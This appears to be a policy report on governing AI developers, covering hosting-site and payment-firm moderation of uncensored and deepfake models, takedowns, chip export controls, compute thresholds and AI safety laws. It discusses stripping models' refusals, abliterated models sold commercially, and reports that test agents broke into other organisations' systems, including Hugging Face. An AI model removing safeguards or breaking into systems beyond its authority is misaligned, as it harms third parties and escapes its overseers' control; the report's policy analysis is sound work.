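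Other sites have different rules. In 2021, GitHub changed its rules to allow security code that could serve either attackers or defenders, though it can still act when someone uses the site to deliver malware in an ongoing attack. That policy suits software, because defenders learn from published exploits, but it also means GitHub is unlikely to block a tool for removing refusals. Ollama, a registry from which users can install a model with one command, has several models in its own library with "uncensored" in their names or descriptions, including some of Hartford's. ModelScope, a large Chinese site run by Alibaba, answers to Chinese authorities, so if American or European officials got Hugging Face to remove a model, the removal wouldn't extend to ModelScope.

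A stricter written policy doesn't always keep prohibited models off a site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) compared Hugging Face's policy with that of Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. Hugging Face prohibited models that depict identifiable people without their consent. Civitai's policy focused on the example images visitors could see and didn't explicitly prohibit such models. The study still found almost 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face, which users downloaded about 78,000 times a month. Nearly 99% of the downloads were of models imitating women.

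More recent checks found similar problems. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities, often with explicit file names. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tested nine of the site's top image tools in July 2026, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. If the company misses models whose names show that they break its rules, it is unlikely to be catching hacking models whose purpose isn't stated.

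### How payment firms changed Civitai

Payment firms have less to do with models than hosting sites do, but they can quickly make a site enforce a rule. Civitai sold memberships and an internal currency called Buzz, which users spent to generate images. Many of its models were small add-ons that teach an image generator to draw a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined 221,304 of the site's add-ons and other items and found that 33,804, about 15%, imitated real people.

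In the spring of 2025, a payment company pressed Civitai to change its rules. The site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stopped people making money from content that imitated real people, and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Civitai still lost its card processor. It announced on May 20 that the processor would leave in three days, and the processor left a day early, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card.

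Civitai banned all models of real people that week. It told users that potential new payment partners required the ban before they would continue talks, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment firms may not have been the only cause. But the timing suggests that it was the deciding one, because journalists had been documenting the abuse for a long time and Civitai imposed the ban within days of losing card payments.

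The ban led Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* checked a list of the deleted models made by Wagner and Cetinic and found about 5,000 of them, at most a tenth, on Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative site. Many users also moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which announced its own restrictions in July, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media (2025). Others had kept the files or could share them privately. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites a guide from another site, SeaArt, on where to find deleted Civitai models.

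These figures count models, so they don't show how many fewer abusive images people made. A few popular models could account for most of the use, and popular models are the most likely to be reposted. Still, a victim whose likeness was easy to find with a quick search in April may have been harder to target in June.

The pressure had a narrower effect on the rest of Civitai's sexual content. By October 2025 the company was taking card payments on a separate, tamer site called Civitai Green, while its original site remained what Civitai (2025) called "freedom-first". The company had also promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers.

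Payment firms have the most influence over developers who sell access to models, such as Abliteration and Venice.ai, though both could turn to cryptocurrency. They have much less influence over someone who gives an uncensored model away, because there is no payment to stop. They could try to reach that person by cutting off Hugging Face, but that would be drastic, since it would also hurt the 200,000 companies that use the site for ordinary work.

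### What happens after a takedown

Police and network companies were shutting down criminal services long before anyone was removing AI models, and the services usually come back. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. Google measured a drop of about 70% in the world's spam, but spammers rebuilt their networks elsewhere, and spam was back to its old level by the second half of March 2009.

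Takedowns of drug markets have had similarly limited effects. In November 2014 an international police operation called Onymous closed Silk Road 2.0 and other hidden websites where people bought drugs. The criminologists David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that many dealers gave up but others adapted, and that the effect was limited in time and scope. Drug prices didn't rise, so buyers probably had little trouble finding sellers. Sellers could continue on large markets the police had missed.

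The closest comparison to a model-hosting site may be HackForums, a forum where people advertised booter services, which knock websites offline for a fee. Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks after the forum closed that part of its marketplace in 2016. Attackers still had their tools, but customers had lost a convenient place to find a seller. When the American authorities closed 15 booter websites and arrested some of the people behind them in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Closing a single service had a much shorter effect.

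The effect of a takedown seems to last for weeks or months, and longer when the authorities act against many services together. A deleted model may return faster than a botnet or a drug market, because a copy works as well as the original, while a botnet's owner has to hijack computers again and a drug dealer has to win back buyers' trust. But booter customers needed a service that worked every day, whereas a careless developer might try a deleted link once and then choose an ordinary model.

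Delaying access by a few months would still be useful if defenders were repairing software in the meantime. Blocking is therefore most useful in the first days after a capable model's release, before thousands of people have a copy.

### Research, censorship and file sharing

Security researchers object that removing uncensored models would take away tools they need. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a program for removing refusals, says that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, and his claim is doubtful because 10a Labs found that general chatbots are the most common applications built on these models. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that the models help professionals investigate flaws, though he worries about their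 free distribution. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, because nobody can control a model after its release.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, has mixed feelings and would like researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. A host could meet part of that need by giving named security teams access to models that it hides from everyone else. This would work better than having users click to accept conditions, but it would exclude some capable amateurs, and an approved user could still leak the files.

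Censorship by private companies is a more general worry. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and similar companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, and describes how pressure on the games site Itch.io affected artists. The article also accepts that Civitai's models were causing harm. Payment firms can apply the same pressure in both cases without first giving the games designer or model maker a vote or a court hearing. Hugging Face's power to moderate whatever new types of content it chooses raises a similar problem, even if its motives are good. Clear rules, published reasons for removals and a working appeals process would partly answer this objection, but the company has been silent about the October removal.

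Strict rules could also push makers towards file-sharing networks, where users download pieces of a file from one another and no central site holds a copy to delete. At least one public index already lists open models shared this way. If a host's uncensored models moved to such a network, the host could no longer count them, put conditions on them or give their names to investigators.

Woodward replies that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone. 10a Labs' data supports him, since much of the use of Hartford's models comes from a registry that offers them by default. File sharing also works badly for huge models unless enough people keep hundreds of gigabytes available for strangers to download. Many hobbyists and small teams will probably use whatever appears first in a search, so hiding the most dangerous models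 from search results could reduce casual use while causing researchers less trouble than deleting them would.

Blocks by hosting sites and payment firms would barely affect an expert criminal or a hostile state. Either could cheaply remove GLM-5.3's refusals from a private copy and never upload the result to a site that might take it down.

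## Whether limits on computing power reach developers who use little of it

A criminal with a private copy of a model doesn't need a hosting site but still needs chips to run it. A few companies make nearly all the powerful chips, so governments have tried to influence AI developers by controlling computing power, or compute. A company training a frontier model can't easily avoid these controls, but someone who downloads the finished model may need too little compute to be affected.

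### Why governments regulate chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because a large training run fills a building with machines and uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a company from buying chips. It is also quantifiable, because a regulator can set rules based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is a rough guide to what the model can do.

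*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that the supply chain for high-end AI chips is extremely concentrated. A few factories make virtually all of these chips, and the factories rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres.

These advantages shrink as the amount of compute falls. A government can find a data centre with 50,000 chips by how much power it draws, but a single server in an office looks much like other office equipment.

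### The controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review. In May BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

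Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy export-controlled chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network isn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since November 19, narrows this gap by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries.

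Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

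Smuggling weakens these limits. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as indisputable that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, though the number of chips is unknown.

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, much as banks check their customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The new export rule gives large data centres a reason to find out where a customer's parent company is, but it isn't a check on everyone who rents a server. Cloud companies can also look for signs of AI training in how customers use the chips. Ansari cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers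 who try to disguise their work, and a customer can also split a job between several suppliers.

Reporting thresholds apply to models trained with more than a given amount of compute. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties. The American federal reporting requirement ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report.

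Controls built into chips are the least developed. The simplest would check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. CSET thinks this is affordable and would generate leads for investigators, but finds that significant shortcomings limit its value. Congress is negotiating a version of the idea, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a committee draft that would give the government up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the draft would accept periodic inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving smuggled chips elsewhere.

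Chips that count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit would be a stronger control, but they don't yet exist in a form that regulators could trust. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

### Training, modifying and running a model

How much these controls affect a developer depends mainly on whether it is training a frontier model or running one. Barnett estimates that training one takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas a few chips can run the trained model. China's DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 10,000 chips to train. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives 2.788 million chip-hours for its final training run, equivalent to about 2,000 chips working for 58 days.

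Modifying a finished model can take far less computing power than training one. If the $1,200 that Vonk quotes for removing GLM-5.3's refusals were all spent on chips rented at $2 an hour, it would buy 600 chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used nearly 5,000 times as many. But companies increasingly use large amounts of computing power to improve a model after its main training, which is how Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the much more dangerous GLM-5.3.

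| | Training a frontier model | Removing a model's refusals | Running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approximate need** | 10,000 to 100,000 chips for weeks or months | Hundreds of chip-hours | One server with about eight chips |
| **Export controls** | Slow it in restricted countries | Almost no effect | Limit the number of copies running at once |
| **Checks on cloud customers** | Could identify a very large customer | Would have to cover small rentals | Would have to cover small rentals, and miss private machines |
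| **Reporting thresholds** | Apply | The added compute is far too small | Don't count it |
| **Controls in chips** | Could reveal or cap it once they exist | Would have to be in almost every server | Would have to be in almost every server |

The November rule can slow frontier training while barely affecting people who modify or run models. Its limit is equivalent to 95 servers with eight H100s each, so a data centre can rent several servers to a Chinese customer without coming near it. With the full 760 H100s, a developer could match the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final run in about five months. But if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about ten years on the same chips.

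The export controls also apply by nationality, regardless of how careful the developer is. A careful Chinese company needs a licence, while Abliteration, which operates from California and sells GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, doesn't. The controls can still affect American hobbyists and criminals indirectly, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. If a chip shortage delays those companies, it also delays everyone who adapts their models. This effect is limited, since the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from developing DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.3.

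### Two effects of falling costs

The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time, because chips get cheaper and developers find more efficient ways to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two results. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a particular ability. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the company that already spends the most.

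Suppose a large company spends $100 million on each model, a small one spends $1 million, and the compute a dollar buys becomes three times as effective every year. The small company can match the large company's first model after 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. By then the large company's newest model has benefited from the same hundredfold improvement, so the small company is still 4.2 years behind. If the large company spends more each year, the lag grows.

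Dangerous abilities will therefore usually appear first at the companies that spend most, which gives those companies time to test for them and warn others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies could also use their better models and larger supply of chips to detect and block attacks. But a lead doesn't guarantee a defence, because even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

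Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousand times fewer than the language model GPT-3 from the same year. Similar tools for designing biological molecules could help someone develop a weapon, and a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 operations would not cover them.

Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers can use only the models they train themselves. That assumption is wrong for anyone willing to download a model. The small company in the example doesn't have to wait 4.2 years if another developer publishes an equally capable model after six months.

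### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Falling costs also wear away any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from N₀ operations to N₁ is

t = log(N₀ / N₁) / log(g).

Estimates of g differ widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a factor of about 3 a year, while a later paper by Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table assumes an ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train and adds a middle rate for illustration.

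| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

One server with eight chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could complete 10^23 operations in about a year. A developer could therefore train the model in an office, on hardware that no current reporting rule would cover.

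The compute that small developers need may fall more slowly. Epoch AI notes that some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for large models by a factor of 10 to 50, but some scale-dependent improvements do little for small models or make them worse. A rate measured on the largest training runs could therefore overstate how fast small ones improve.

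Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary research. Even a fixed threshold covers a growing number of large models as frontier developers use more compute, and some experts want the EU to raise its figure to 10^26. Raising it would exempt companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also let a small developer with a more efficient method build a more capable model without reaching the threshold.

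Governments might instead try to slow the search for efficient methods. Barnett (2025) tested whether limits on compute would do that. He listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Limiting every researcher to eight H100 GPUs would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Nine of the 36 needed negligible compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

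His figures leave out failed experiments and later trials on larger models, so a strict limit might have prevented more than half. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. The remaining half would have been enough to keep lowering the cost of training.

### Whether small developers catch up

In the example with two companies, the lag never disappears. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the lag will eventually stop mattering, because each further increase in compute improves a model less than the previous increase did.

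They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times. The models learn to predict human text, and the part of their prediction error that more compute can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.155), where C is the effective compute. As a share of the removable error at the start, the gap between them after t years is

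3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t).

Both developers improve by a factor of 3.92 each year, and the leader's growing budget raises its factor to 14. The gap between them peaks at 24% after about 3.3 years, then falls to 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. After ten years, the leader is spending over $300 million on a model, while the meek developer is still spending $1,000.

The convergence is slow, and part of it assumes unrealistic spending. If the leader's spending kept growing at the same rate, it would pass $100 trillion in the twentieth year, roughly the world economy's annual output. Slower spending growth wouldn't preserve the leader's advantage, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that even a halt in the growth of training compute after five years would change the gap very little. The result depends more on the scaling formula, and an older formula moves the peak to about nine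 years.

People who only want to run a model catch up much sooner, because the cost of running one has been falling by a factor of at least nine each year. Real data partly support the argument. Cheap commercial models have been closing in on the best ones, but the gap for small open models has stayed the same or widened.

Better text prediction isn't the same as a more dangerous ability. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by practising tasks, as GLM-5.3 did with hacking. Contests are another exception, because a slightly stronger competitor can win most of the time.

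*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that whether the gap between developers with more and less compute closes depends on how ability is measured. It must eventually close if the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test. Without a maximum, it closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Chess programs can keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a better program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people.

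The same difference appears between short and long attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier model gets each step of an attack right 99% of the time and a small model 98%. They are nearly equal on a single step, but on an attack with 100 steps and no chance to correct a mistake, the frontier model succeeds 37% of the time and the small one 13%.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's compute can maintain a lasting gap in abilities that have no maximum, but only delays those that just need to be good enough. They put guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon in the second group. The number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may belong in the first group. Even where small developers will eventually catch up, the gap usually widens first, which may leave enough time to prepare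 defences.

### What small models can already do

Small models may already be capable enough for some harmful uses. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the compute needed to repeat several kinds of real campaign, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He broke each campaign into texts, images and recordings, and measured the compute needed to generate them with models under 30 billion parameters.

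Ten V100s, which are old Nvidia chips, would meet even Puri's highest estimates of the compute the campaigns needed. A buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars, and export controls didn't cover them. Puri also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and training a spam filter. Each job needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work.

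Puri's estimates show that the machines could produce the material, but not that it would fool anyone. He acknowledges that developers may tune models to score well on tests, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The harms are also mostly separate frauds and deceptions rather than a single catastrophe. The results are strong evidence that compute limits won't stop this kind of abuse, but they reveal little about models that could help cause a disaster.

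### Attacks that need scale and attacks that need one success

Defenders of compute limits can reply that chips determine how much an attacker can do, even when anyone can download the model. A state with a thousand servers can run a thousand times as many hacking agents as a criminal with one. Limits would also reduce how many copies of itself an escaped AI system could run. Puri accepts that more compute means more harm for mass surveillance or drone swarms.

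He answers with the example of a deadly pathogen, which an attacker might design with very little compute. Whether a limit on compute helps against this depends on how many attempts the attacker needs. In the table, each attempt has an invented 1% chance of success, independent of the others.

| Attempts the attacker can afford | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
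| 1,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, cutting the attacker's compute from 1,000 attempts to 100 prevents nine in ten of the expected successes. That is an excellent result if the harm is theft from ordinary companies. If one success would be a catastrophe, the cut only reduces the chance of catastrophe from near certainty to 63%. A second tenfold cut would reduce it to about 10%, but it would have to restrict someone with only enough compute for 100 attempts, and many students and small companies have more than that.

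The number of attempts may also depend on something other than chips. Laboratory work may restrict how often someone can try to make a pathogen, so halving their compute might change nothing. Limits on computing power are more useful against attacks on software. If defenders have far more chips than attackers, they can search more code for flaws and repair them first.

### How long governments can keep the option

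In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how much longer governments will be able to stop dangerous AI development if they decide they must. He considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold. Under the ban, countries would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

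The plan depends on acting before anyone trains such a model. If somebody published its weights, governments would have to monitor every group of chips able to run it. If the developer instead kept the weights private and agreed to delete them, there is still no known way to prove that no copies remain. Barnett also thinks it would be almost impossible to undo the discovery of more efficient training methods, and difficult to recover chips after they have spread to many owners.

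Nobody can predict when it will be too late, so he recommends acting early. Governments would track existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent chips from large data centres instead. Only the limit on sales is aimed at small developers. It would let a cloud company see much of their work, but it would take away the privacy and independence that lead many of them to run their own models. It also wouldn't affect the powerful laptops and older chips they already own.

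An unknown deadline is a good reason to take precautions that require little effort, such as tracking where large numbers of chips go. It is a weaker reason to take demanding ones, because the deadline might be far away or might already have passed for some abilities.

Time is tightest for limits that rely on chips counting their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If the computation needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.4 × 10^23 after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^22 after eight. One present-day server with eight chips could do the first training run in a little over two years and the second in about two months.

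## Legal duties and who falls outside them

Limits on computing power restrict what a developer can buy, but a law can order a developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release even if it already has all the chips it needs. For this to work, the law has to cover the developer, and officials have to be able to find it and impose a penalty it cares about. The AI safety laws of late 2026 mostly bind large companies, as legislators intended.

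### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for providers, the companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images. Providers must document these models and comply with copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission can also place a model in this stricter class because of its abilities, so the provider of a powerful model can face the stricter duties even if efficient training kept it below the threshold.

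The rules apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require safety measures and order a company to withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

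The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed.

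Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those break-ins, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. If the exemption applies, it matters well beyond these two companies, because a misaligned system could do its worst damage before its developer releases it.

Most people who modify models fall outside the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, and those duties cover only the modification. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the final training run would be about 930,000 chip-hours. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes perhaps 600. In The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, a Commission spokesperson defended the rule, saying that many European businesses only adapt existing models and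 shouldn't face the full burden for a small change. The rule is sensible for a company adding its product manuals to a chatbot, but a compute threshold doesn't distinguish that from removing a model's safeguards.

The Act's open-source exemption lets a company that publishes a model under a free licence skip some paperwork, but not if it charges for commercial use or if the model poses systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*. The exemption therefore shouldn't protect the publishers of the most capable open-weight models. The duties may still be hard to enforce. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to develop ways to check claims about compute and test results. Lawfare's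 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, because its planned numbers look too small.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when releasing it, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework,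 follow it and summarise its risk assessments.

SB 53 can therefore reach a well-funded company that is rushing to release a model. If xAI now released a model above the threshold without a system card, as it did with Grok 4, it would break California law. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation and, according to the California Legislature's analysis, applies only to the large developers. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million.

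The law does not cover someone who removes the refusals from another company's frontier model, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough of their own compute to pass the threshold. Many capable open-weight models are also below the threshold. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of California's threshold and less than half of the EU's. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reports the criticism that thresholds miss smaller models trained more efficiently, and falling training costs will make this worse.

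California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need another law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, including by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping independent audits. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also treats which companies to cover as an open question for California.

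The largest companies can also have a serious accident without triggering SB 53's reporting duty. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

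The state nonetheless subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on November 15, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). A lawsuit like this can show other companies that carelessness is expensive, but it works because OpenAI is located in San Francisco and has a lot of money.

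New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and, unlike SB 53, lets regulators write detailed rules (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)). Illinois passed a similar law that takes effect on the same day and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These laws add requirements for companies that are already covered but extend coverage to hardly any others. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds.

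### Washington's voluntary checks

The federal government relies on developers' cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026, ruled out compulsory licensing and told officials to create a system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before its public release. The National Security Agency administers classified tests of the models' abilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government discussed a draft evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others on August 4 but had no plans to publish it. Developers outside that group would have trouble copying the standard without access to the text.

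Open-source models are outside the framework, and no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). So Abliteration could operate from California and sell a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, while Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing how to submit their own models for review. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the framework's secrecy and the lack of regulation of Abliteration.

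The US government can coerce AI developers when it wants to. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing their release. The controls worked because Anthropic held the only copies of the models.

### China's rules

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, with no compute or revenue threshold. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services. Regulators can order a company to fix or suspend a service.

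An unusually exact technical standard from 2024 requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A company that builds on somebody else's model must use a registered one. This rule gives small software teams a reason to choose a model that has passed some checks, even if they know nothing about safety. It also shows that a government can regulate small services if it is willing to approve each one.

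The system also imposes political censorship, since much of the standard concerns content the state dislikes. It does little about catastrophic risk from open-weight models. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and they regulate services more than model weights. Z.ai could satisfy them by offering a chatbot in China that follows the content rules, and still publish weights that anyone abroad could retrain.

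### Which developers the laws bind

The table applies these laws to the types of developer described earlier. The column for American states includes New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January.

| Developer | EU AI Act | American states | US voluntary checks | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small software team** | Rarely bound as a model provider, though some uses bring other duties from December 2027 | No | No | Yes, if it serves the public in China |
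| **Well-funded company in a hurry** | Yes, if it offers models in the EU | Yes, above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Only if it agrees | Yes, for public services in China |
| **Opponent of safeguards** | Rarely, because the modifications are small | No | No | Only for public services in China |
| **Criminal or hostile state** | In theory, if it supplies a large model | In theory, if it trains a frontier model | No | Criminals, in theory, for public services in China |
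| **Hobbyist** | Almost never | No | No | Only for public services in China |

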